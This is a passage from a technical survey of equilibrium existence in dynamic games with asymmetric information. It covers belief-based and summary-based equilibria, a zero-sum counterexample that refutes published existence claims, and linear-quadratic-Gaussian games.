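Ouyang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a two-period game. The state X(1) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She either keeps the state, which earns her a bonus c, or switches its sign, which earns nothing. Bob does not see her choice. Both then see a signal Z that equals the *original* state X(1) with probability 0.8, and Bob chooses +1 or −1. Bob pays Alice the bonus, if any, and the following amount:

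| | Bob chooses +1 | Bob chooses −1 |
|---|---|---|
| New state X(2) is +1 | 2 | 0 |
| New state X(2) is −1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's summary is the current state, and Bob needs no summary. Let q be Bob's belief that X(2) is +1. Bob's expected cost is 2q if he chooses +1 and 1 − q if he chooses −1, so he chooses +1 if q is below 1/3 and −1 if q is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 he is indifferent, and Ouyang and colleagues have him choose +1.

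Alice's continuation payoff therefore jumps as q passes 1/3, falling from 2 to 0 if the new state is +1 and rising from 0 to 1 if the new state is −1. The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists require continuous payoffs, so they do not apply to Alice's decision in period 1.

Ouyang and colleagues get around this by adding a fictitious player who chooses Bob's two beliefs, one for each signal. This player's loss is the squared distance between those beliefs and the ones that Bayes' rule gives for Alice's strategy. In any equilibrium of this enlarged game, the beliefs are correct and Alice's strategy is a best reply to them, as the backward calculation requires. Barelli and Meneghel's theorem for discontinuous games guarantees an equilibrium if, at every combination of strategies and beliefs that is not an equilibrium, some player has a reply that secures a definite gain even when the combination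 changes slightly.

If none of Bob's beliefs is exactly 1/3, Alice's payoff does not jump and the condition is easy to verify. If one of them is, the proof uses the strategy where Alice always keeps the state. In the hardest case, this raises her expected bonus by at least c/12 and lowers her other payoffs by at most 2, so the proof works for c above 24.

A direct comparison of Alice's payoffs gives the stronger result that, when c is above 2, she does better to keep the original state whatever Bob does. Let b be the probability, given what Alice knows, that Bob will choose +1. If the original state is +1, keeping it earns her c + 2b and switching earns 1 − b. If it is −1, keeping it earns c + 1 − b and switching earns 2b. Because Alice keeps the state when c is above 2, Bob's belief is 0.8 after the signal +1 and 0.2 after the signal −1, so he chooses the opposite of the signal.

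These strategies remain an equilibrium for c as low as 1.4. With c = 1.5, Alice's expected payoffs are:

| Original state | Probability that Bob chooses +1 | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The last entry shows how a secret deviation works. If Alice switches −1 to +1, Bob still most likely sees the signal −1, believes that the new state is +1 with probability only 0.2, and pays 2. Alice correctly expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, but she would lose the bonus, so she does not gain by deviating. This result depends on a large enough bonus. Tang and colleagues prove that if Bob sees Alice's action instead of the signal and c is between 0 and 1/3, the game has no belief-based equilibrium.

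### No common observations

The method also works when the players never observe anything in common. The beliefs π⁽ⁱ⁾ then follow a fixed path that everyone can calculate from the strategies before play begins. A player can still influence what others see privately, but no event during the game alters this path. Ouyang and colleagues compare this to Hans Witsenhausen's construction for teams, in which the shared belief also evolves deterministically.

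No common observation can contradict the beliefs, so Bayes' rule always applies and the arbitrary reset is never needed. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that here the equilibria found by the backward calculation are perfect Bayesian equilibria. They leave open how to find perfect Bayesian equilibria in their general model.

Suppose Bob receives no signal and c = 0.2. In equilibrium, Alice always keeps −1 and keeps +1 with probability 2/3, so Bob believes the state after her action is +1 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and is indifferent. He chooses +1 with probability 4/15. If the original state is +1, Alice then earns 11/15 whether she keeps or switches it, so she is willing to randomise. If the original state is −1, she earns 14/15 by keeping it and 8/15 by switching.

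This equilibrium depends on how Bob resolves his indifference. If the rule calculated for period 2 were "choose +1 whenever q is at most 1/3", period 1 would have no solution. At beliefs up to 1/3, Alice would always make the new state +1, so the correct belief would be 1. At higher beliefs, she would always make it −1, so the correct belief would be 0. Solving backward may therefore require returning to a later stage and choosing a different equilibrium there.

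### The version built on perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The 2018 paper by Tavafoghi and colleagues uses the same approach but aims for perfect Bayesian equilibria, which it calls SIB-PBE. The two versions differ as follows:

| | Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2018 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Common belief | One for all players | One for each player |
| Noise | Every state and every private observation is possible after any actions | No such assumption |
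| What the summaries must predict | The others' summaries and the player's payoffs; taken together, also the next summaries and common observation | The state and the others' summaries |
| Equilibrium | Perfect Bayesian | Bayes-Nash |

The noise assumption prevents a player from privately noticing a deviation. Tavafoghi and colleagues say they could relax it, provided that whenever one player can detect a deviation, all players can detect it at the same time from the common information. Otherwise, one player would know that the common belief rests on a mistaken prediction while the others still trusted it. But the assumption concerns only what players observe. If the summaries record a player's own actions, a single common belief still gives probability zero to the skilled worker who shirked. The later paper solves that problem by using separate beliefs.

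Like the method for strategy-independent beliefs, both versions miss equilibria in which players reward or punish past actions that no longer affect payoffs. Tavafoghi and colleagues give an example in which two players play the following game twice. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 1 chooses U | Player 1 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 chooses L | 8, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Player 2 chooses M | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
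| Player 2 chooses R | 2, 10 | 0, 0 |

When actions are public, the players can play (U, L) first, then (U, R) if player 2 chose L and (D, M) otherwise. Player 2 earns 13 by complying and at most 12 by deviating, but no SIB-PBE can use such a threat of switching to (D, M).

Tavafoghi and colleagues argue that such arrangements are fragile when players misread actions, and state that this one survives error rates of up to 1/5. But if the misreadings are private, the arrangement fails at any positive error rate. Player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose L, so player 1 attributes any other observation to noise. Player 1 then expects player 2 to choose R next and prefers U to the punishment D. Without a punishment, player 2 gains by choosing R in the first period.

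Tavafoghi and colleagues show that a stage has a solution if the next period's values are continuous in the common belief. To prove this, they first require every player to choose every action with at least a small probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies, and then let that probability shrink to zero. The last period always meets the condition because no values follow it. A SIB-PBE also exists if the players can find summaries that make the belief update independent of strategies. For example, suppose types evolve independently, actions are public, and each player's payoff depends on the others' types but not on their own. The players can then ignore their own types, so their actions reveal nothing about those types.

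The counterexample by Tang and colleagues is zero-sum, so it also refutes the claim by Tavafoghi and colleagues that every zero-sum game in their framework has a SIB-PBE. The proof of that claim uses the fact that the value of a finite zero-sum Bayesian game is continuous in the players' common prior belief. In Alice and Bob's last period, that value is the smaller of 2q and 1 − q, which is continuous. Backward induction, however, uses Alice's payoff in each state separately, and those payoffs jump at q = 1/3 even though their average does not.

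## When belief-based equilibria fail to exist, and which summaries are safe

The backward calculations for games with signalling produce an equilibrium only if every stage has a solution. In 2015, Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that their model, which has private, independent types and public actions, always has a belief-based equilibrium. A game in which two players each move once is a counterexample.

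### The conjecture

Every finite game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so the conjecture by Ouyang and colleagues concerns the form of the strategies. They conjectured that at least one such equilibrium always meets Condition C, which requires every player, given the same private type, to act in the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same common belief. If some equilibrium of a game meets this condition, the game has a belief-based equilibrium.

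The conjecture was plausible because a player whose opponents use only the common belief and their types has no reason to use other information. But the standard existence proof for finite games shows only that some equilibrium exists, and players in that equilibrium may respond to parts of the past that no longer affect payoffs, as they do when they punish one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

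A stage-by-stage proof is difficult for a different reason. The usual fixed-point theorems require continuous payoffs, but the continuation value can be discontinuous, as in the broadcast-channel game.

Ouyang and colleagues proved existence for a subclass they call Game M, in which actions do not influence the types and no player's payoff depends on that player's own type, though it may depend on the others' types. The players may move in turn and see earlier moves. The adviser who always wants the traveller to take the toll road is an example, because the adviser's payoff does not depend on which road is clear. In the equilibrium they construct, all players ignore their own types, so actions reveal nothing and the signalling-free beliefs are correct. A player who did act on their type would gain nothing immediately and could not change how the types evolve or what the others believe. The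 theorem does not settle existence for games in which the players cannot do without signalling.

### A game without a belief-based equilibrium

In the counterexample of Tang and colleagues, a variant of Alice and Bob's game, Bob sees whether Alice keeps or switches the state instead of seeing a noisy signal, and her bonus c for keeping it is between 0 and 1/3. As before, Bob pays her 2 if his choice and the new state are both +1, 1 if they are both −1, and nothing otherwise, plus any bonus. The game fits the 2015 model because the state is Alice's type, Bob has no private information, and actions are public.

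Let v be the probability that Bob chooses +1 after Alice keeps the state, and w the probability that he does so after she switches it. Alice's expected payoffs are:

| Original state | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | c + 2v | 1 − w |
| −1 | c + 1 − v | 2w |

She is indifferent in both states if c + 2v = 1 − w and c + 1 − v = 2w. The first equation gives w = 1 − c − 2v. Substituting this into the second gives 3v = 1 − 3c, so

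v = 1/3 − c and w = 1/3 + c.

Bob is still willing to randomise only if his belief q that the new state is +1 equals 1/3. Let r be the probability that Alice keeps a state of +1, and s the probability that she switches a state of −1. Both of these actions make the new state +1, so by Bayes' rule Bob's belief is

q = r ÷ (r + 1 − s) after she keeps the state, and q = s ÷ (s + 1 − r) after she switches it.

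Setting both to 1/3 gives 2r + s = 1 and r + 2s = 1, so r = s = 1/3. With these four probabilities, each player is indifferent between their actions, so the strategies are an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is unique. Equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so any equilibrium strategy for Alice is also in equilibrium with the v and w above. Both lie strictly between 0 and 1, so Alice's strategy must leave Bob indifferent after each action she takes. If she took only one of the two actions, his belief after it would be 1/2 and he would not be indifferent. She must therefore use both, which forces r = s = 1/3. By the same reasoning, Bob must leave Alice indifferent in both states, which forces the values of v and w.

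Bob's belief is thus 1/3 whichever action he sees, but he has to choose +1 with probability 1/3 − c after one action and 1/3 + c after the other. A belief-based strategy allows him only one probability, b, at the belief 1/3. Keeping the state would earn Alice c + 3b − 1 more than switching if the state is +1, and c + 1 − 3b more if it is −1. These two differences add up to 2c, so at least one is positive. In a state where the difference is positive, Alice would always keep the state instead of randomising as the equilibrium requires. The strategies of Ouyang and colleagues may also use the signalling-free belief, but that is 1/2 after both actions, so Bob still can't vary his probability with the action.

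With c = 0.2, Bob chooses +1 with probability 0.13 after Alice keeps the state and 0.53 after she switches it, and pays 0.77 on average. In the version from the last section where he sees nothing, he pays 0.83. He learns nothing about the new state from Alice's action, but seeing it saves him money because he can use it to make keeping the state less attractive to her.

When Bob chooses, Alice already has her bonus if she kept the state, and his two choices give him the same payoff. He is therefore responding to past behaviour that no longer affects anyone's payoffs. The method for strategy-independent beliefs misses equilibria of this kind, but it always finds another one. Alice and Bob's game has no equilibrium of any other kind.

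### How robust the failure is

The equilibrium exists if Bob can use Alice's action as well as his belief. It is a sequential equilibrium, because Alice takes each action with probability 1/2 and so never surprises him. In the model of Ouyang and colleagues, belief-based strategies may depend on the public state, so the modeller could allow this by adding a public component that records Alice's last action. Payoffs and dynamics would not change. Whether a game has a belief-based equilibrium can therefore depend on how the modeller represents the state.

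Belief-based strategies can also come arbitrarily close to equilibrium in this game. Suppose Alice switches a state of −1 with probability 1/3, as before, but keeps a state of +1 with probability 0.34. Bob's belief is then about 0.338 after she keeps the state and 0.336 after she switches it. Because these beliefs differ, a belief-based strategy can assign probability 1/3 − c to the first and 1/3 + c to the second. Alice is then indifferent, and with c = 0.2 Bob could gain less than 0.003 on average by always choosing −1 instead. Moving Alice's probability of keeping +1 from 0.34 toward 1/3 makes Bob's possible gain as small as desired. At exactly 1/3 the two beliefs coincide, so a belief-based strategy can no longer treat the two cases differently.

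If the bonus c is above 1/3, always keeping the state guarantees Alice c + 1/2, which is more than the 2/3 + c/2 that the strategy above guarantees. She then keeps the state in every equilibrium. Whether such an equilibrium can be belief-based depends on what Bob believes after a switch, which now has probability zero. Ouyang and colleagues let the modeller choose this belief. If it is 1/3, Bob is indifferent after a switch, and he can deter Alice from switching by choosing +1 with a probability between 1 − c and (1 + c)/2. Under the rule of Vasal and colleagues, Bob infers nothing from a switch, so his belief is 1/2 after both actions and he always chooses −1. Switching from +1 to −1 then earns Alice 1 instead of c, so under their rule the game has no belief-based equilibrium for c between 1/3 and 1 either.

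### A published existence proof

In *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, Vasal (2020) claims to prove that belief-based equilibria always exist in the model with private independent types. Alice and Bob's game belongs to that model but has no such equilibrium, so the proof must contain an error.

Vasal recognises that stage payoffs can be discontinuous and tries to avoid the problem by looking for an equilibrium of the whole game at once. The proof first requires every player to choose every action with probability at least ε, so that Bayes' rule always applies. It then considers only strategy profiles in which players act the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same belief. If the set of these profiles is compact, meaning closed and bounded, a fixed-point theorem is supposed to give an equilibrium in it. Finally,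 ε shrinks to zero, and the limit of these equilibria is supposed to be belief-based.

The set of admissible profiles is not closed. For a given pair of public histories, let S be the set of profiles under which the two histories lead to the same belief, and R the set of profiles in which players respond identically to both. A profile is admissible if it lies outside S or inside R. Vasal argues that S and R are closed, but the definition uses the complement of S, and the complement of a closed set is open. A sequence of profiles outside S can therefore converge to a profile that is in S but not in R, and so is not admissible.

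Alice and Bob's game has a sequence of admissible profiles whose limit is not admissible. In this sequence, Alice keeps a state of +1 with probability 0.34, then 0.334, then 0.3334, and so on, while Bob always uses 1/3 − c and 1/3 + c. The two beliefs differ in every profile, so each profile is admissible. In the limit, both beliefs equal 1/3 but Bob's two responses still differ, so the limit profile is not admissible.

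The fixed-point theorem also requires a convex set, one that contains the average of any two of its members, and the set of admissible profiles is not convex. Suppose Bob again uses his two different responses. The profile with r = 0.4 and s = 0.2 and the profile with r = 0.2 and s = 0.4 are both admissible, because the two beliefs differ in each. Their average has r = s = 0.3, which makes the beliefs equal, so it is not admissible.

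Imposing the minimum probability ε doesn't restore existence. If ε is below 1/3 − c, the players can still use their equilibrium strategies and the argument for uniqueness still applies, so the restricted game has no belief-based equilibrium even before ε shrinks. Vasal also deduces from the existence claim that every stage equation has a solution, and this conclusion fails too.

For zero-sum games, Vasal cites an existence proof in Hamidreza Tavafoghi's 2017 doctoral thesis. That result cannot be correct either in the general form the note reports, because Alice and Bob's game is a zero-sum counterexample to it and to the similar claim by Tavafoghi and colleagues. The game does have a value, 2/3 + c/2. Alice can guarantee this amount and Bob can hold her to it, but in equilibrium he can do so only by making his choice depend on her action.

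### Summaries that guarantee an equilibrium

The sets in Vasal's proof are badly behaved because the common belief depends on the strategies, so changing a strategy also changes which histories lead to the same belief. Tang and colleagues instead study summaries that the modeller fixes in advance. Player i's summary Kᵢ(t) is a function of the player's common and private information at time t. The player must be able to update it from its previous value and the latest observations and action, using a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. Examples are the last observation, or the number of times a player has taken some action.

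Players are free to use more than their summaries, so an equilibrium in summary-based strategies has to withstand deviations to any strategy, including those that use the complete history. This differs from models of bounded rationality, in which players cannot remember more than their summaries or a more complicated strategy lowers their payoff.

Fix the other players' strategies, and suppose player i knows hᵢ, which gives the summary the value kᵢ. The summary is an *information state* for player i if, after every action aᵢ,

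- the probabilities of the next summary Kᵢ(t+1), given hᵢ and aᵢ, depend on hᵢ only through kᵢ, and
- the expected payoff in the current period, given hᵢ and aᵢ, depends on hᵢ only through kᵢ.

Player i then faces a Markov decision process whose state is the summary, so player i has an optimal strategy that depends only on the summary. But whether a summary is an information state can depend on the opponents' strategies. If an opponent starts to react to what happened two periods ago, player i can no longer predict the opponent's behaviour from a summary that omits it.

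The summaries (K₁, …, K_N) are *mutually sufficient information* if each player's summary is an information state whenever all the others use strategies based on their own summaries. To verify this, it is enough to show that

P(x, k₋ᵢ | hᵢ) = P(x, k₋ᵢ | kᵢ)

for all such strategies. This resembles the last condition on summaries in the hidden-actions model, but there players compress only their private information this way and then replace the common information with beliefs that depend on strategies.

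If the summaries are mutually sufficient, the game has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in summary-based strategies. Tang and colleagues also prove that it has a sequential equilibrium of this form.

Today's summary may not reveal yesterday's, so players who remember only their summaries lack perfect recall. The mixed strategies that Nash's theorem guarantees may then have no behavioural equivalent, so the theorem does not by itself prove that an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists.

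Tang and colleagues therefore work with behavioural strategies throughout. Like Vasal, they first give every action a minimum probability ε. Given any summary-based strategies for the other players, player i solves the Markov decision process backward to find the set of optimal probability distributions over actions for each value of the summary. This set is convex because any mixture of optimal choices is optimal. Since every value of the summary occurs with positive probability, the transition probabilities and payoffs vary continuously with the others' strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which every player plays a best reply subject to the minimum probabilities. As ε goes to zero, some sequence of these profiles converges. In the limit, each player's strategy is optimal among those based on the player's summary, and by the information-state property, no strategy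 that uses more of the player's history can do better.

This argument succeeds where Vasal's fails because the summary does not change with the strategies. A summary-based strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each value of a fixed summary, so limits and averages of such strategies have the same form.

The result for sequential equilibrium uses the payoff-based definition. For each ε, the expected payoff Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) is the same for all histories with the same summary. This still holds in the limit, where the strategy uses only actions that maximise Qᵢ after every history, including those that never occur in equilibrium.

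### Summaries that keep every equilibrium payoff

Mutually sufficient summaries may exclude equilibria that the players would prefer. Tang and colleagues show this with another small game. Alice first decides whether to take 1 from Bob, who sees her choice. Bob then either rewards her with 1 or fines her 1, and neither choice affects his own payoff.

Suppose Alice remembers everything and Bob's summary is empty. These summaries are mutually sufficient. Bob gains nothing by remembering, because his choice does not affect his own payoff. Since Bob does not remember whether Alice took from him, she loses nothing by taking. She therefore takes 1 in every summary-based equilibrium, and Bob ends with −1.

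If Bob remembers what Alice did, there is another equilibrium, in which he rewards her if she took nothing and fines her if she took 1. She then earns 1 by taking nothing and 1 − 1 = 0 by taking 1, so she takes nothing and Bob ends with 0. No summary-based equilibrium gives him that payoff. The threat is credible because Bob loses nothing by carrying it out.

A stronger condition prevents such losses. The summary Kᵢ is *unilaterally sufficient information* for player i if, for all strategies g,

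P(x, h | kᵢ) = F(hᵢ | kᵢ) · Φ(x, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ),

where h = (hᵢ, h₋ᵢ) contains all players' histories, F depends only on player i's own strategy, and Φ depends only on the others' strategies. The first factor means that what player i discards carries no information about how the others play. In statistical terms, kᵢ is a sufficient statistic for the others' strategies. The second means that the summary predicts the state and the others' complete histories as well as hᵢ does. It has to do so whether or not the others summarise anything, which is why the condition is unilateral.

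In the last example, Bob's empty summary fails the condition. What he discards is Alice's action, and its distribution is her strategy.

More generally, the equation implies that player i's history is independent of everyone else's given kᵢ. Data that player i shares with another player appear in both histories, so the histories can be independent given kᵢ only if kᵢ determines those data. A unilaterally sufficient summary therefore contains all the common information and can shorten only the private part of the history.

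If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, the summaries are also mutually sufficient. Tang and colleagues prove that summary-based Bayes-Nash equilibria then give exactly the same set of payoffs as all Bayes-Nash equilibria. The same is true of sequential equilibria. The four theorems are:

| If the summaries are | Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Sequential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually sufficient | A summary-based one exists | A summary-based one exists |
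| Unilaterally sufficient for every player | Summary-based ones give all equilibrium payoffs | Summary-based ones give all equilibrium payoffs |

The proof for Bayes-Nash equilibrium replaces player i's strategy gᵢ with its average over the histories that share a summary:

ρᵢ(aᵢ | kᵢ) = Σ F(hᵢ | kᵢ) gᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where the sum runs over hᵢ.

Suppose a player's cost is low today. Under gᵢ, the player contributes to a public good for certain if the cost was also low yesterday, and with probability 1/2 if it was high. If the public history and today's cost imply that yesterday's cost was low with probability 0.8, the averaged strategy contributes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The player can use a new private random draw instead of yesterday's cost, which served only to randomize the action.

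Replacing gᵢ with ρᵢ leaves everyone's expected payoff unchanged, whatever strategies the others use, so a deviation that was unprofitable against gᵢ is still unprofitable against ρᵢ. Replacing the players' strategies one at a time turns any Bayes-Nash equilibrium into a summary-based one with the same payoffs.

The weights F must not depend on the other players' strategies. If we averaged Bob's strategy in the game of rewards and fines over what he expects Alice to do, the result would be "always reward", because he expects her to take nothing. That matches his equilibrium behaviour, but Alice would respond by taking 1.

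For sequential equilibrium, Tang and colleagues make the same replacement in each of the strategy profiles with small mistakes that define the equilibrium. They show that the other players then face the same transition probabilities and expected payoffs after every history. Player i's new strategy is also optimal after every history, because it uses only actions that the old strategy used after some history with the same summary, and an action's expected payoff depends only on the summary.

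### Payoffs that rest on strange beliefs

The result does not extend to weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin with sides marked +1 and −1, and each sees only their own coin. Bob first chooses to take or pass, and Alice sees his choice. If he takes, he gains 0.2 and Alice loses 1. Then both simultaneously name −1, 0 or +1. Alice gains 1 if she names 0 or the side that Bob's coin shows. Bob loses 1 if they name the same number. Alice's coin does not affect either player's payoff.

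In one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, Bob always passes, then Alice names 0 and Bob names −1, so Alice earns 1 and Bob earns 0. If Bob did take, Alice would become certain that his coin matched hers. She would be indifferent between naming her coin's side and naming 0, and would name her coin's side with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Bob does not know her coin, so from his perspective she is equally likely to name any of the three numbers. Whatever he names, he expects to lose 1/3, which is more than the 0.2 he would gain by taking.

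After Bob has moved, his action alone is a unilaterally sufficient summary for Alice. If her strategy uses only this summary, she behaves the same way whatever her coin shows, so a single belief must justify her behaviour. If she thinks Bob's coin shows +1 with probability p, naming −1 earns 1 − p, naming 0 earns 1, and naming +1 earns p. No value of p makes all three equally good, so there is at least one number she never names. Bob can name that number and lose nothing, so he takes. Alice then earns at most 0 in total, so the payoff of 1 is lost.

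The original equilibrium relies on Alice drawing opposite conclusions about Bob's coin from the same action, depending on how her own, unrelated coin landed. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this. Tang and colleagues note that the same loss occurs under Joel Watson's 2017 definition, which tests each belief update for consistency separately but does not compare Alice's beliefs across the two outcomes of her coin. Sequential equilibrium requires the two beliefs to agree. Fudenberg and Tirole's definition also rules out such conflicting beliefs, because Bob cannot signal something he does not know. In two-player games, Pierpaolo Battigalli's 1996 definition is equivalent to sequential equilibrium, and nothing is lost under it. Tang and colleagues conjecture that nothing is lost under it with more players either.

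### Which summaries qualify

Tang and colleagues classify the natural summaries in several of the standard models:

| Model | Summary | Mutually sufficient? | Unilaterally sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with no state and public actions | Any running summary of past actions that all players share | Yes | Not in general |
| Everyone sees the state and past actions | Current state | Yes | Not in general |
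| Common belief independent of strategies | Common belief and all private information | Yes | Not in general |
| Private independent types, public actions | Whole public history and own current type | Yes | Yes |

The first row includes the empty summary, which corresponds to repeating an equilibrium of the one-period game. It also includes a count of how often anyone has defected, which supports some punishments but not all. The second row gives another proof that Markov perfect equilibria exist. The third row gives another proof that the equilibria of Nayyar and colleagues exist, and also shows that a sequential equilibrium of that form exists. In all three rows, players may discard public data that an opponent could use to reward or punish them, which may make some equilibrium payoffs unattainable.

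In the fourth row, players lose nothing by forgetting their own past types. Given the public history, different players' types are independent, and the probabilities of a player's past types depend only on that player's own strategy. Vasal and colleagues' earlier result on feasible payoffs did not establish that players lose nothing by forgetting, because it did not show that the replacement strategies still form an equilibrium.

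A similar summary works when the players are teams. *Dynamic games among teams with delayed intra-team information sharing* (2023), also by Dengwang Tang and colleagues, extends the model with private types to teams whose members share information after a delay. According to the paper, the summary that combines all the common information with a compressed form of the private information is unilaterally sufficient there. The paper then replaces the common information with a belief, which leads to a backward calculation. With this replacement, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, and the paper gives a game among teams that has no belief-based equilibrium. This example refutes the conjecture of Ouyang and colleagues.

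Keeping the whole public history is safe, but the history grows every period. Using the common belief instead avoids this growth, but a belief-based equilibrium may not exist. Tang and colleagues leave open whether any summary that, like the common belief, depends on the strategies can guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

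## Linear games with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs

A common belief is usually a long list of probabilities, and backward induction has to cover every list the players might hold. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) games, the belief can shrink to a few numbers. The state moves linearly, the noise follows a normal distribution, and each player minimises a cost that is quadratic in the state and the actions. With two players,

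X(t+1) = A X(t) + B₁U₁(t) + B₂U₂(t) + W(t),

Yᵢ(t) = HᵢX(t) + Vᵢ(t),

where Uᵢ is player i's action and W and Vᵢ are independent noise. If the state consists of n numbers, such as a position and a velocity, then A, Bᵢ and Hᵢ are matrices of known constants.

### Beliefs with a mean and a covariance

Suppose a player believes that X is normal with mean m and variance s, and then observes Y, which is X plus noise of variance v. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is also normal, with

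mean m + s/(s + v) · (Y − m) and variance sv/(s + v).

The new variance does not depend on the value of Y, so the player can calculate it in advance. Linear dynamics keep the belief normal as well. If the state has several components, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. This updating method is called the Kalman filter.

Quadratic costs suit Gaussian beliefs because the expected value of X² is m² + s, where m is the mean of the belief about X and s is its variance. An action shifts m but does not change s, so a single player can act as if the state were equal to m. The best action is a multiple K of m. The player can design the filter that computes m without knowing the costs, and can find K without knowing the noise. Engineers call this the separation of estimation and control.

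### The regress of estimates

This separation fails when two players have private observations. Player 2 acts on an estimate of the state, so player 1 needs to estimate that estimate. Player 2 also estimates player 1's estimate, so player 1 needs to estimate that too, and so on.

In a one-period game, the regress causes no difficulty because each player can compute every estimate in it from a single observation. Suppose the state has mean 0 and variance 1, and each player sees it with independent noise of variance 1. If player 1 observes y, their estimate of the state is y/2, their estimate of player 2's estimate is y/4, the next estimate is y/8, and so on.

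Now let the state change once, by an independent amount with variance 1, and let each player make a second observation. Ignoring actions, player 1's estimates of quantities in period 2 are weighted sums of player 1's two observations:

| What player 1 estimates | Weight on first observation | Weight on second observation |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Player 2's estimate of the state | 0.20 | 0.40 |
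| Player 2's estimate of player 1's estimate | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The weights are no longer proportional, so player 1 cannot work out the second estimate from the first. Two numbers are still enough here because there are only two observations. But each additional period adds an observation, and the number of different estimates can grow with it.

*Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) traces the difficulty to Rufus Isaacs's book on differential games. In the 1960s, researchers solved some cases in which one player sees the state exactly or sees nothing. When both players had imperfect observations, the researchers' formal solutions could require each player to remember everything.

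### Sharing enough information

Gupta and colleagues avoid the regress by extending the method for strategy-independent beliefs to LQG games. If the common belief does not depend on strategies, it is normal, and its mean M(t) and covariance Σ(t) follow

M(t+1) = F¹(M(t), Z(t+1)) and Σ(t+1) = F²(Σ(t)).

F¹ is affine, and Z(t+1) is the new common information. The players can calculate the covariance at every time step before the game starts, so only the mean has to serve as the state. The continuation value is a quadratic function of M(t), so backward induction can store that function's coefficients instead of solving a separate game at every point on a grid.

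In each stage game, a player's best action is a linear function of their estimate of the state and the action they expect from the other player. Suppose actions are single numbers, and player 1 lowers u₁ by r₁ for each unit they expect u₂ to rise, while player 2 responds in the same way with r₂. If r₁r₂ is between −1 and 1, repeated best responses converge to a single pair of strategies. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the matrix version of this condition holds at every stage, the game has exactly one common information based Markov perfect equilibrium, even when players may use nonlinear strategies. The equilibrium strategies are linear apart from a constant. Without the condition, an equilibrium may still exist, but they do not claim that it is unique.

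Their two-stage example shows how the calculation works. The initial state X(1) and all the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. Player 1 sees y₁ and player 2 sees y₂, each equal to X(1) plus noise. They choose u₁ and u₂, and

X(2) = X(1) + u₁ + u₂ + noise.

The first observations and actions then become public. Player 2 receives a noisy reading y′ of X(2) and chooses v. The final state is X(3) = X(2) + v + noise. Player 1's cost is the expected value of X(3)² + u₁², and player 2's is the expected value of X(3)² + u₂² + v².

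Before player 2 sees y′, the common belief about X(2) has variance 4/3 and mean

m = (y₁ + y₂)/3 + u₁ + u₂.

The reading changes player 2's estimate to x̂ = m + (4/7)(y′ − m), and the best action is v = −x̂/2. Substituting this gives expected remaining costs of m²/4 + 37/21 for player 1 and m²/2 + 41/21 for player 2.

In the first period, player 1 minimises the expected value of m²/4 + u₁², given y₁. Player 1 expects y₂ to be y₁/2. If u₁ = a·y₁ and u₂ = b·y₂, the conditions for best replies are

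a = −(1 + b)/10 and b = −(1 + a)/6.

Their only solution is a = −5/59 and b = −9/59. In this game r₁ = 1/5 and r₂ = 1/3, so their product is 1/15 and the uniqueness condition holds.

This equilibrium is unique only among those that the algorithm looks for. As an earlier section mentioned, player 2 can also threaten to respond to deviations by choosing

v = −x̂/2 + λ(u₁ − a·y₁).

Raising u₁ by one unit now changes the expected final state by 1/2 + λ instead of 1/2. The solution becomes

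a = −(5 + 10λ)/(59 + 22λ) and b = −(9 + 2λ)/(59 + 22λ).

Every λ except −59/22 gives a Nash equilibrium. The formulas of Gupta and colleagues give these values:

| λ | a | b | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0 | −0.167 | 1.86 | 2.20 |
| 0 | −0.085 | −0.153 | 1.85 | 2.14 |
| 1 | −0.185 | −0.136 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| Limit as λ grows | −0.455 | −0.091 | 2.20 | 2.01 |

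At λ = −1/2, player 2 would fully cancel the effect of any action by player 1 on the expected final state, so player 1 does nothing. A large positive λ would magnify any error by player 1, so player 1 takes on more of the control effort in the first period and player 2 takes on less.

### Learning from visible actions

In *Signaling Equilibria for Dynamic LQG Games with Asymmetric Information* (2021), Deepanshu Vasal and Achilleas Anastasopoulos look for perfect Bayesian equilibria in which players use linear strategies and their actions signal their private information.

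The Gaussian version of the model with private types and public actions shows why linear strategies are convenient. Suppose the common belief about player i's type has mean μ and covariance S, and everyone expects the action u = Lx + c, where x is the type. After seeing u, the others believe that the type has

mean μ + SLᵀ(LSLᵀ)⁻¹(u − Lμ − c) and covariance S − SLᵀ(LSLᵀ)⁻¹LS,

before applying the dynamics, provided that LSLᵀ has an inverse. The superscript T stands for the transpose of a matrix. If the type is a single number and L is not zero, the action reveals it completely. If the type has two independent components with variance 1 and the action is their sum, the variance of each falls to 1/2. An action equal to the first component would reveal that component and say nothing about the second.

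Both the mean and the covariance now depend on the strategy L that others expect. But neither the action taken nor a secret deviation changes the covariance. If the other players use linear strategies, player i therefore faces a linear problem with quadratic costs, and has a linear best reply if that problem has a solution. The players still need to find an L that is a best reply to the beliefs it produces.

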